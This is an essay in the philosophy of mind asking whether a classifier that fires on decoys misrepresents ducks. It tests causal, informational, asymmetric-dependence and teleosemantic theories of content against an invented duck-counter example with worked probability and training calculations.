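# When an artificial system responds to the cue but the intended object is absent: is it an error?

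## The question and a worked case

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state of a system that is about something beyond itself. A belief that it will rain, for example, is about the weather. Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain, in terms a natural scientist could accept, what makes a physical state about one thing rather than another. They have had particular trouble explaining how such a state could be mistaken.

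The same puzzle arises for artificial systems. A classifier may identify ducks by a feature that ducks usually have, and it will still respond to that feature when there is no duck. Perhaps the system has wrongly represented a duck, or perhaps it has correctly represented the feature and only the people who took it for a duck detector are mistaken.

Some terms help keep the two descriptions apart. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a pattern of activation in a neural network. Its *content* is what it represents as being the case, which determines when the vehicle is accurate. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a vehicle's content is false or inaccurate on a given occasion. The *intended object* is what designers, users or the theorist take the system to represent. The *cue* is the input feature that the system actually responds to, and a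 *decoy* is anything that carries the cue but isn't the intended object. *Decoupling* is a change of circumstances after which the cue no longer goes with the intended object.

Engineers use "representation" more loosely than this. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the word usually refers in machine learning to an internal encoding that a model can operate on, whereas philosophers have long separated representation from mere correlation or causal sensitivity. Both sides in the dispute over ducks can agree that the classifier has an encoding that tracks something, but they disagree about its content.

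### Why error matters

Smoke in a forest means fire in the sense that philosophers call natural meaning. Smoke cannot mean fire falsely in this sense, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the spots on Colleen's skin, which naturally mean measles only if she has measles, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which keeps its meaning even when she is well. Thoughts are like the sentence in that they keep their content even when they are false.

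Many philosophers go further and hold that a state represents something only if it could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) associates this view especially with Paul Grice, and gives the example that a state is the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. If everything that could cause a state also counted as making it accurate, calling the state accurate would only mean that it had occurred. There are exceptions, such as the belief that two and two make four, which is never false, so the principle is best limited to states about facts that could have been otherwise, as the duck classifier's would be.

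The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes this point to researchers who study the internals of neural networks. These researchers often start from correlation and causation, as philosophers once did. But people can think about Santa Claus, and because he doesn't exist, their thoughts can't correlate with him or be caused by him. A theory built only on those relations therefore leaves something out.

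### The duck counter

The following case is invented, with figures that make for easy arithmetic. An engineer trains a camera system to count ducks. The system has an internal state, R, that fires exactly when a floating duck outline is present, and each firing adds one to the count. The training set holds 1,000 images. Of the 500 with a duck, 490 show the outline; in the other ten the duck is diving or has its back to the camera. Of the 500 without a duck, 5 show the outline anyway, because driftwood can have that shape. So R fires 495 times in training, and a duck is there on 490 of them:

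P(duck given R) = 490/495, or about 0.99.

The engineer then moves the camera to another lake, with 20 ducks and 80 plastic decoys, all afloat in plain view. R fires 100 times. P(duck given R) falls to 0.20, while P(outline given R) stays at 1, as in training. The only change is outside the camera, where the cue now usually appears without the intended object.

There are four outcomes to separate.

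| Outcome | Example | Training images | New lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue with object | A duck in plain view | 490 | 20 |
| Cue without object | Driftwood, a plastic decoy | 5 | 80 |
| Object without cue | A diving duck | 10 | 0 |
| Correct output that the object did not cause | A decoy sets off R while a real duck sleeps behind it in the reeds | 0 | 0 |

The other 495 training images have neither duck nor outline. To explain the last row, suppose one frame contains a decoy and, hidden behind it, a sleeping duck. R fires and the count goes up by one. The frame does contain one duck, so the output is correct, but the duck had no part in producing it. The count would have been the same had the duck flown off an hour earlier. The figures above rest on the stipulation that this never happened, but someone who had only the figures could not check, since a lucky hit and an ordinary one contribute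 equally to P(duck given R).

The title question concerns the second and fourth outcomes. The diving duck is less puzzling because R does not fire, so there is no vehicle whose content might be false, unless one takes R's inactivity to represent the absence of ducks.

### Four kinds of failure

People who argue about the decoys are often talking about different failures. R has false content, or misrepresents, on a given occasion if what it represents as being the case is not the case then. A part malfunctions if it does not do what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joe's pineal gland, which can have the function of secreting melatonin even if damage has left it unable to secrete any.

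Falsehood and malfunction can each occur without the other. On the new lake, the camera's lens, sensor and network all work as they did in training, so if R's content is false there, it is false without any malfunction. If a short circuit sets off R just as a duck paddles past in full view, the camera has malfunctioned, but R is still accurate, whether it means "duck" or "duck outline". Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, considered a theory that conflates the two by allowing a belief to be false only when the mechanism that produced it was working abnormally. He noted that on such a theory any belief acquired in the best circumstances must be true. That is hard to accept, because a birdwatcher with good eyes, in good light, can still mistake a well-made decoy for a duck.

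A sign is reliable or unreliable over a run of occasions in a particular setting. R was a reliable sign of ducks in training, but that doesn't make the five driftwood firings true of ducks. On the new lake it is an unreliable sign, even though a duck is present for 20 of its firings. A state can also be wrong reliably. In the chapter *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins describes someone who systematically misrepresents shrews as mice, so that shrews repeatedly cause the same wrong thought.

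A system can also fail at the user's task. If the camera reports 100 ducks where there are 20, it fails a user who wanted to count ducks. But the same camera in the same state would give the right answer to a shopkeeper who wanted to know how many duck-shaped things were afloat. Success at the task also doesn't show that the content was true each time. If one duck dives as one log drifts into view, the camera misses the duck and counts the log, so the errors cancel and the total is correct.

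Three of the four are not in dispute in the duck case. The camera does not count ducks accurately, R is an unreliable sign of ducks on the new lake, and no component has broken down. The open question is whether R's content is false when a decoy triggers R.

### The disjunction problem

A natural first theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, has trouble accounting for mistakes. In an example from Jerry Fodor, a person who has a mental symbol for horses sees a cow on a dark night and thinks that a horse is there. Everyone would call this a mistake. But the cow caused the symbol to occur, so on this theory the symbol means something like "horse or cow on a dark night", and the thought is true. This difficulty is called the "disjunction problem" because the theory gives the symbol an either-or content where it should give it a simple one.

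Fodor's 1984 paper gives the argument in general form. Suppose that situations of type S usually cause a symbol R, but situations of another type, T, occasionally cause it too. R then correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone. If correlation determines content, R should therefore mean "S or T", and the instances caused by T are true, although we would like to say that R means S and that those instances are false. The same argument applies to every further apparent error, since each new cause can be added to the list. Cummins describes misrepresentation on this theory as always "upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content".

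The duck counter fits the pattern exactly. In training R goes with ducks at 0.99, and with "duck or duck-shaped driftwood" at 1. On the new lake it goes with ducks at 0.20, and with "duck or decoy" at 1. It also goes with the outline at 1 in both places, and this may tempt one to conclude that R meant "outline" all along. That is too quick. Any detector will correlate at least as well with its immediate trigger as with the thing the trigger is a sign of, so if the best correlation always fixed content, no detector of this kind could represent anything further off than its trigger. (Why a state should represent the distant object at all, when the pattern on the sensor lies closer, is the distality problem, a relative of this one.)

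One reply is to count only the causes at work during learning. Fodor found this reply in the work of Fred Dretske, whose theory makes content depend on the information a state carries. The teacher ensures that only S causes R while the pupil is learning, which fixes R's content, so later instances caused by T are false. Fodor first objected that no sharp moment divides learning from use. This objection is weaker against a network whose weights an engineer froze at a definite time than against a child. His main objection still applies to the network. T is sufficient for R after training, so presumably it would also have been sufficient during training if it had been present. The engineer happened to show the camera no plastic decoys, but a decoy would have triggered R. Once we include what would have happened, training established a correlation between R and "duck or decoy", so the original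 problem remains.

A defender can answer that the engineer would have marked the response to the decoy as a mistake and trained it away. That may well be true, but Fodor argued that the teacher's intentions would then determine what R means, when the aim was to explain content without assuming any in advance.

Another reply is based on normal conditions. A voltmeter that reads zero because its terminals have corroded gives a wrong reading; nobody thinks that its zero means "no voltage or corroded terminals". Fodor accepted this verdict and attributed it to our knowing what the instrument is for. He contrasted the voltmeter with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with both the air temperature and his body temperature. The coin is not for measuring either one, and he found no reason to say that it represents the air temperature while his body merely interferes.

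There are other proposals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed way to separate the causes that determine content from those that do not. According to the encyclopedia, attempts to do so repeatedly risk presupposing the notions they are meant to explain.

### Original and derived content

The voltmeter's reading has derived content, because it means what it does only because people built the instrument to measure voltage and read it accordingly. The content of a percent sign or a red octagon at a road junction is also derived, since people could have agreed to use either for something else. Thoughts seem to be different, since people can think about crossing a road without first agreeing on a convention. Content that does not depend on anyone's prior intentions or conventions is called original, or underived.

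The question about the decoys is easy to answer if it is about derived content. The engineer meant R to stand for ducks, so all 80 decoy firings are errors relative to that intention. If the shopkeeper buys the camera, all 100 firings are correct relative to the new use. But someone who asks whether the camera itself has made a mistake usually wants to know more than whether R fired as a user intended, and whether there is more to know depends on whether R has any original content.

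Causal theorists presuppose that a purely physical system can have underived content, so they do not rule out machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that anyone who built a genuinely thinking robot would have to give some of its internal components such content. Fodor, however, held that only sentences in a "language of thought", the inner code in which he believed minds work, have underived content. Everything else, including tree rings, represents through the attitudes of those who use it. On his view, unless a duck counter had such a code, R would be about ducks only because people take it to be.

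### The main positions

Information theorists hold that R represents what it carries information about, and they need some further condition to keep the decoys out of its content. Teleosemantics ties content to functions, usually what a state or mechanism was selected for, so whether a decoy firing is an error depends on whether training kept R for its connection with ducks or with outlines. Others take the content to be the object's appearance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a rival reading of the frog's visual system, on which the frog's eye signals a black spot, not a fly. By the same reasoning, R is right about every decoy. Those who look to the purposes of designers and users count a decoy firing as an error as long as people use the camera to count ducks. Some philosophers recognise error only in a system that could detect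 and correct it for itself, which the duck counter, as described, cannot do. On a further view, a correct response counts as perceiving an object only if the object helped to cause it, so the count can be right even though the camera never detected the sleeping duck in the reeds.

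## Theories that tie content to information

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank whether or not a driver looks at it. Fred Dretske wanted to build an account of the mind from facts like this. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), which summarizes his 1981 book, argues that information existed before there was anyone to interpret it, and that minds developed out of it. If he is right, a philosopher can explain what a state is about without first assuming a designer or reader who gives it meaning.

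The approach also fits the way neuroscientists work. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, note that researchers who study early vision often take a cell to represent whichever stimulus makes it respond most strongly, a method that goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments in 1959. Information is also selective in roughly the way beliefs are. Suppose every sphere in a room happens to be plastic. A detector that responds to shape carries the information that an object is a sphere but not that it is plastic, because only chance connects the two. A person can likewise believe that something is a sphere without believing that it is plastic.

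### Dretske's condition

Dretske defined information in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The duck counter knows nothing in advance, so k drops out.

Dretske gave three arguments for requiring certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a bird is a duck (probability 0.91) and the information that it is male (also 0.91), but not the information that it is a male duck, since the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Second, information would be lost in copying. If C makes B 0.91 probable, and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable, although each step met the standard. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94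 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that the person has that information. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's work, Suppes called the requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan.

The definition implies that nobody can receive false information. Dretske wrote that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so he needed more than information to explain belief.

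### Content fixed during learning

Dretske explained error by distinguishing a type of symbol from its individual instances. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use that type of mark to carry information about water. If a careless mapmaker puts a blue patch where there is only desert, the patch still means water, and the map is wrong. Dretske proposed that brain states get their meaning through learning, as ink does through convention. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting the child's responses, until a type of brain state consistently occurs in response to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state of that type, and the child has a false belief. On this proposal, error is possible only after learning is over.

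The duck counter's training set serves as its learning period. In that set, P(duck given R) was about 0.99. Because this is less than 1, R did not carry the information that there was a duck, even when there was one. The probability of an outline was 1 given R, compared with 0.495 across all the training images. R therefore carried the information that there was an outline, and training developed it to carry that information. All 80 decoys on the new lake have the outline, so none of the firings they cause is an error. R would be in error only if it fired with no outline in view, for instance because of a short circuit.

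A defender who wants to raise P(duck given R) to 1 cannot easily exclude driftwood, although Dretske allowed that some possibilities do not count. For example, the spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go slack, but we treat it as fixed when we ask what the needle indicates. Dretske called such background facts "channel conditions". Driftwood is harder to set aside because it appeared in training and set R off five times. Deleting those five images would not help either. All 490 remaining activations of R would then be responses to ducks, but only because of the deletion, and Dretske required a lawful connection. The same requirement excludes "duck or duck-shaped driftwood", which also fits the training data perfectly, because R does not depend on what the outline is made of.

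Dretske also described a test for cases in which a state carries two pieces of information. All water contains oxygen, so a child who has learned to recognise water has also been responding to things that contain oxygen. Showing the child rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, can reveal which of the two the child's concept is about. In the camera, R fires for a decoy but not for a diving duck, so the same test shows that it is sensitive to the outline.

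The test is hard to reconcile with Dretske's own aeroplane example. If R's response to a decoy shows that R is about outlines, the child's response to an aeroplane should show that the child has a concept of winged things in the sky. To call that response a mistake about birds, Dretske has to rely on what happened during the lessons. Fodor's objection then applies again, because an aeroplane overhead during the lessons would have had the same effect.

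### Strict and weak indication

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma, using an ambiguity in Dretske's notion of indication that Peter Godfrey-Smith discussed in 1992. If a state indicates only what it correlates with perfectly during learning, then what it represents is definite. But misrepresentation is then impossible during learning and can occur only after the surroundings change. Buckner finds this unrealistic because animals often make mistakes in training, their environments are noisy and sometimes deceptive, and human experts keep improving for decades.

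If indication requires less than a perfect correlation, mistakes can also happen during learning, but too many things qualify as the content. Buckner imagines a state that controls how a bird takes its food and that correlates, to differing degrees, with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Similarly, with a threshold of 0.9, the duck counter's R indicates ducks, birds, animals and outlines. The lower threshold permits the reading on which driftwood and decoys cause errors, but gives no reason to prefer it. Dretske looked for such a reason in his 1988 theory, in what reinforcement recruits a state to do, while Buckner looks to a system's ability to detect its own errors.

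### Choosing the best correlation

Another option is to drop the fixed bar and ask which candidate does best. Marius Usher proposed this in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). In Artiga and Sebastián's formulation, a state R represents a thing S if two conditions hold:

1. P(R given S) is higher than P(R given any other thing).
2. P(S given R) is higher than P(S given any other state of the system).

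Chris Eliasmith proposed a similar theory in 2000. He takes a state's content to be the set of causally related events on which the state has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions".

These theories allow for a good deal of error. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats mistakes as a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain, even when nothing has malfunctioned. He gives the example of a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 moments are dangerous, and that the animal's alarm state occurs in all 10 but also in 99 of the 990 safe ones. More than 90 per cent of the alarms are false, but the state still means "danger" because it is ten times as likely to occur in a dangerous moment as in a safe one. So R can still mean "duck" even though most of its firings on the new lake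 come from decoys.

What prevents it is that the outline does better. Mutual information, the measure behind Usher's conditions, comes in bits. For a single pairing, such as R's firing with a duck's presence, it is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more probable one makes the other:

- R and duck: log₂(0.990 / 0.5) ≈ 0.985 bits
- R and outline: log₂(1 / 0.495) ≈ 1.015 bits

The margin is small because driftwood was rare in training, but on Usher's theory only the ranking matters. The next table adds two narrower candidates. Its last column gives the average mutual information, which also takes into account the images that did not trigger R.

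| Candidate | P(candidate given R) | P(R given candidate) | Single pairing (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.889 |
| Duck in plain view | 0.990 | 1 | 1.015 | 0.959 |
| Duck-shaped driftwood | 0.010 | 1 | 1.015 | 0.005 |
| Outline | 1 | 1 | 1.015 | 1.000 |

Any candidate that always triggers R scores 1.015 bits for the single pairing, so the two narrower candidates tie with the outline. The average breaks the tie, again in the outline's favour. More data would not change the result in favour of the duck, because Eliasmith's phrase "all stimulus conditions" also covers the new lake. Across both places, R fires 595 times, and a duck is present 510 of those times. P(duck given R) therefore drops to 0.86, while P(outline given R) remains 1.

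Usher writes of classes of objects, so perhaps an outline should not be on the list of candidates. If it is removed, the decoy best meets the first condition, because all 85 decoys, wooden and plastic, triggered R, while 10 of the 520 ducks did not. R would then mean "decoy", and its 510 responses to ducks would be the mistakes.

Artiga and Sebastián describe a natural case of the same kind. The dronefly is harmless, but predators avoid it because it looks like a honeybee. If bees evolved away from the shared appearance, droneflies might come to trigger the predator's state more readily than bees do. On a theory like Usher's, the state would then mean "dronefly", which would not explain why a hungry predator passes up harmless food. The behaviour makes sense if the state means "bee". This is a good argument about predators, but it is weaker when applied to the duck counter, which only adds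 one to a total whenever it detects anything with the outline. Its behaviour can be explained without mentioning ducks, unless the explanation includes the engineer's reasons for building it.

Eliasmith also requires that what a state represents not be linked to it by the system's own computations. Artiga and Sebastián point out that without this requirement, a brain area that responds to faces would probably represent activity at an earlier stage of vision, since it correlates better with that activity than with faces. The requirement would likewise stop R from representing an earlier layer of the network. But it does not rule out the duck-shaped outline, because the outline is out on the water, outside the system.

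Robert Rupert's 1999 theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is limited to mental terms for natural kinds, such as biological species, and holds that a term refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. If the theory extends to R, and if neither outlines nor decoys are natural kinds, then R refers to ducks, which have a success rate of 98 per cent, and every firing caused by a decoy is an error. But if another species of bird had the same outline and never dived, its success rate would be 100 per cent and R would refer to that species instead. Artiga and Sebastián also object to the restriction to natural kinds. If kinds of light or of neural activity count as natural kinds, the nearer causes are again candidates for what R refers to. If they do not, the theory excludes things that some mental states do represent.

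Large networks also pose a practical difficulty. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows as models get larger. In a larger model, a researcher who looks for the activation that correlates best with the presence of ducks is therefore more likely to find one that does so by accident.

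### Misinformation and falsehood

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a different account of what goes wrong. For him, a signal's informational content consists in how it changes the probabilities of the possible states of the world. A signal misinforms if it changes them in the wrong direction, for example by raising the probability of something that is not the case. R raises the probability of a duck from 0.5 to 0.99, so it misinforms when driftwood sets it off and there is no duck.

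That is a defect, but it is hard to see as falsehood. If a forecaster gives a 99 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, she has not said anything false, though she would have if she had said that it would rain. Likewise, a signal that makes a duck 99 per cent probable leaves a 1 per cent chance that there is no duck, which includes cases where driftwood causes the signal.

Misinformation in this sense is also too common. R's firing raises the probability of duck-shaped driftwood as well, from 0.005 to about 0.0101. So when a real duck sets R off, R raises the probability of driftwood that is not there, and it misinforms on all 490 of its successes. Counting only the possibility whose probability rises by the largest factor does not help, because the driftwood's probability slightly more than doubles while the duck's slightly less than doubles.

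Whether R misinforms when it fires at a plastic decoy depends on where the probabilities come from. Under the training probabilities, it does. But on the new lake R fires at every object, so its firing leaves the probability that an object there is a duck unchanged at 0.20. Under the new lake's probabilities, then, R carries no information about ducks and cannot misinform anyone about them.

Isaac (2018) suggests in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* that this sort of mismatch might explain misrepresentation. Information theory assumes that its sources are ergodic, which means roughly that a long enough sample shows the statistics that hold throughout. Isaac looks for error in violations of that assumption. Decoupling violates it with respect to ducks, since the old sample no longer describes them. But the connection between R and the outline has not changed. To find an error here,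 one would still have to show that R's content comes from the statistics that changed.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem compares laws rather than frequencies. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse" only because horses have that effect, whereas horses could have it even if no cow ever did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor holds that a symbol means X if three conditions are met. First, it is a law that Xs cause the symbol. Second, if anything else causes the symbol, that connection depends on the connection with Xs, and not the other way round. Third, the dependence holds at a given time and is not just historical. The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because they first salivated at food, although salivation does not mean food.

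The duck counter is a clean test of Fodor's theory, which suggests here that R means "outline". If ducks evolved a new shape, they would no longer trigger R, but plastic decoys in the old shape still would. If an engineer instead altered the network so that the outline no longer triggered R, ducks and decoys would both stop triggering it. The decoys' connection to R therefore does not depend on the ducks' in the one-way manner that Fodor requires. The ducks' connection does depend in that manner on the outline's, because ducks trigger R only by showing the outline, which would still trigger R without them. Without ducks, the engineer would never have trained the camera and no decoy would have triggered R, but that is a historical dependence, like the bell's on the food.

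The encyclopedia raises the same problem about dogs and the sensory patterns they produce. Fodor gave two reasons for denying that his theory leads to such nearby contents, and Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute his reasoning. It seems to help that people can recognise dogs in many ways, such as by their look, their bark or a remark from a friend, because the connection between dogs and thoughts of dogs then does not depend on any single pattern. But according to the encyclopedia, the patterns do not depend on the dogs either, so there is no basic connection on which all the others depend. This defence would not apply to the camera anyway, because the camera has only one way of responding to ducks.

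Fodor could also reply that he offered his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary. A counterexample would then have to be a state that meets the conditions but lacks the content they assign. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* objects to this framing, arguing that the laws must show the required dependence in actual cases. The defence is of little use for the duck counter, because if "duck" fails the conditions, the theory provides no reason to call a firing caused by a decoy false. Strictly, even "outline" fails them, since an engineer can switch R on by setting its activation directly, and that does not depend on anything in front of the lens. The encyclopedia reports a parallel objection that microelectrodes and hallucinogens can produce brain events independently of the things those events represent.

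### Verdicts on the decoy

| Theory | What R means | Is R false when a decoy triggers it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, with P = 1 during learning | Outline | No |
| Weaker indication | Undecided between duck, outline and others | Undecided |
| Usher and Eliasmith | Outline | No |
| Rupert | Duck, if outlines and decoys are not natural kinds | Yes |
| Skyrms | A pattern of changes in probability | It misinforms, by the training figures, but need not be false |
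| Fodor | Outline, or nothing if direct interventions count | No |

Rupert arrives at the content "duck" by excluding its rivals before comparing the statistics. Artiga and Sebastián think that statistical theories need help from some other notion, such as function. R might correlate best with outlines and still have the function of indicating ducks, in which case responding to a decoy would be an error. They add that if function determines content, it is no longer obvious what information contributes.

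## Theories that tie content to selection and training

A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function. The usual explanation is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, whereas the noise gave the animals no benefit. An item's *selected function* is the effect for which evolution, learning or training kept it. Teleosemantic theories usually explain content in terms of selected functions.

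Because such functions come from history, an item keeps its function no matter how many failures there are. If half of all hearts stopped tomorrow, hearts would still be for pumping. Likewise, if R has the function of responding to ducks, its responses to decoys are failures, however many decoys there are. This standard is descriptive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the fact that hearts are for pumping doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

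It is harder to say which histories confer functions. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses Larry Wright's formula: F is a function of S if the presence of S results in F, and S is there because it does F. This formula is too broad. A gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to repair it, but poisoning repairers is not the hose's function. Karen Neander's 1991 definition for physiology is much narrower. It requires that items of the same type contributed to the fitness of an organism's ancestors, and that natural selection favoured the underlying genotype as a result. A neural network has no genotype, so by this definition training could not give R a function.

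Even where there is clearly a selected function, there may be two ways to describe it. Dretske noticed this in 1986 while looking for a natural case of error. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they swim up and die. This seems to be an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where the sediment is, but not if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, because the bacteria's ancestors found the sediment by following the field. In the same way, R's function could be to indicate ducks or to indicate outlines.

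### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan settles such cases by looking at the *consumer*, the mechanism that uses a representation, as well as the *producer* that makes it. In outline, her theory finds a state's content in four steps:

1. Identify the producer and the consumer, which selection or learning must have shaped to work together.
2. Ask what the consumer was selected for.
3. Look at the past occasions on which doing this helped to preserve consumers of that kind.
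4. Find the condition that the state had to correspond to on those occasions if we are to explain the consumer's success. That condition is the content.

A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers, the consumers of the signal, dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger nearby and otherwise only wasted energy. A splash therefore means danger at that place and time. If a beaver splashes when there is no danger, the signal is false, even though the beaver's tail and its neighbours' reflexes work normally. Misrepresentation is a failure of this sort, in which the consumer does its part but the condition on which its success used to depend is missing.

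Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital letter, for the way consumers performed their function on the occasions that preserved them. What is Normal need not be frequent, so a splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms. A signal never has to guarantee what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two only need to have gone together often enough for consumers to benefit. Dretske's account is very different because it requires certainty, and five pieces of driftwood were enough to violate that requirement.

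On this theory, the condition that explains the bacteria's success is the lack of oxygen in the sediment, because swimming along a magnetic field helped them only by bringing them there. By the same reasoning, a frog's visual signal means food, though other teleosemanticists dispute this.

One worry is that success always depends on many conditions. Without gravity, a beaver could not escape by diving, yet splashes are not about gravity. Several interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, and gravity is present whether or not a beaver splashes. Similarly, the duck counter needs daylight and a power supply, but these are also present when R is inactive.

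R's firing can mean a duck at the new lake even though the camera never saw that lake in training. Shea recalls Millikan's observation that a honeybee, which dances to show the direction of nectar, may dance at an angle no bee has used before. The dance still has a definite content, because bees evolved to follow a general rule that links angles to directions. Likewise, a splash at a new pond means danger at that pond.

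### How training could confer a function

Dretske's 1988 theory starts from learning in an individual. Suppose a rat has an internal state that indicates a tone, and pressing a bar brings food only while the tone sounds. Reward gradually gives this state control over the pressing because the state indicates the tone. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state, which now has the function of indicating the tone. If the state later occurs in silence, it misrepresents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that content can explain behaviour only if learning has established it in a way like this.

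In training, R came to control the duck count because of what it indicated. If indication requires certainty, the decoy firings are again correct. If a high probability is enough, R indicated both ducks and outlines, and the details of training help to determine which of the two explains why R was given control.

Engineers usually train networks by *gradient descent*. They measure the network's errors with a number called the loss, calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes the training signal as local, meaning that the system receives a score on individual pairs of input and output, and small adjustments follow.

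Suppose that in training the network reports a probability p of a duck whenever R fires, and that a weight w connects R to this report. Label each image 1 if it contains a duck and 0 if not. With a standard loss for yes-or-no questions, each image on which R fires pushes w by an amount proportional to the label minus p. Since R fired at 490 ducks and 5 pieces of driftwood, the total push is proportional to

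490(1 − p) − 5p

When p is 0.9, the ducks raise the weight by 49 units and the driftwood lowers it by 4.5. The weight rises until p reaches 490/495, or about 0.99, where the two effects cancel. R therefore controls the count because of the 490 ducks and despite the driftwood, which only ever weakened the connection.

If the consumer is the part of the network that turns R into a report, Millikan's steps give R the content "duck", because that part's reports succeeded when a duck was there and failed when there was only an outline. R is therefore false 80 times on the new lake.

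This also improves the reply to Fodor's objection that a decoy would have triggered R if one had appeared during training. Fodor is right about that, but 80 decoys labelled 0 would have lowered p to 490/575, or about 0.85. Only what explains why a state was kept matters here, and that is different from what the state responds to.

### Selection among variants, or adjustment of one system?

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, and some leave more offspring than others. Training usually changes a single network in a calculated direction, so one might doubt that it selects anything.

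*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as selection. In its account, the network is the entity that persists, and selection acts on its current weights. The paper considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation, so the variation is not random, and replies that counting biased forms of search as selection does little harm. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly describes gradient descent as a strong and highly directed form of selection, which amplifies the weight patterns that reduce error.

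Selection may also occur among variants within one network. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) proposes that a network starts with many random features, and that gradient steps strengthen the paths that lead to the useful ones. The strengthened features then form new combinations, which compete in turn. In the duck counter, a crude outline detector might have competed with a detector for rippled water and won. Justin Garson has argued that this sort of differential retention should count as selection even though nothing reproduces. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein also treat training as artificial selection and conclude that language models can meet the teleosemantic condition on representation.

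The label seems to matter little for fixing content. An explanation by selected function requires that an item be present because of its effects, and the weight w is as large as it is because reports based on R reduced the loss. Calculating each change rather than making it at random affects how fast training finds a good weight, but the explanation still holds.

Training differs from selection in two ways that matter here. First, a gradient step is based on a prediction of what a slightly different network would do, so weights that have just changed have not yet contributed to any success. After thousands of steps this hardly matters, because each step started from weights that earlier successes had shaped. Second, training can leave some weights at their random starting values because they never affected the loss. Those weights have no selected function, even if their effects are regular.

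### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea has a theory that does not require a population. In Shea's terms, an output is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- Either the outcome is stabilised or someone designed the system to produce it. An outcome is stabilised if producing it contributed to evolutionary success, to the system's learning to produce it, or, in the case of an organism, to its staying alive.

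Shea sets design aside when he explains underived content, since a designer already has thoughts with content, but he includes learning from feedback as a source of functions. Millikan derived the functions of learned behaviour from the evolved function of the learning mechanism. Her account would be hard to apply to a network, because gradient descent did not evolve. For Shea, feedback can confer a function directly, whatever the origin of the learning mechanism.

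He applies the theory to ALCOVE, a small neural network from 1992 that sorts objects into two categories. If feedback has trained it to put objects of category A into box A, doing so is a task function, because training replaces the weights that lead to wrong answers and stabilises those that lead to right ones. A state's content is then the correlation that, together with those carried by the system's other states, best explains how the system performs its task.

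As a rough test, Shea asks which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger, and most reduce it if it were weaker. For the duck counter, the test favours ducks over outlines. In training, the counter classified 985 of 1,000 images correctly, and it would have classified all 1,000 correctly if R had correlated perfectly with ducks. R already correlated perfectly with outlines, so that correlation could not be strengthened. Weakening either correlation would have lowered the score by about the same amount, to 888 if R had missed a fifth of the outlines and to 887 if decoys had replaced a fifth of the ducks in plain view.

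The test would not favour ducks as the content of every state in the network. Suppose that an earlier state detects the outline and its only effect is to switch R on. The two states always fire together, so they have the same statistics. A similar problem arises in the middle layer of ALCOVE, where Shea finds that the test does not settle what the states represent. He then prefers the assignment that shows how the system solves its problem in stages, from features to individual objects to categories. By that standard, the earlier state represents an outline and R represents a duck. If the camera were shown a plastic decoy, the earlier state would correctly represent its outline, and R would then misrepresent the decoy as a duck.

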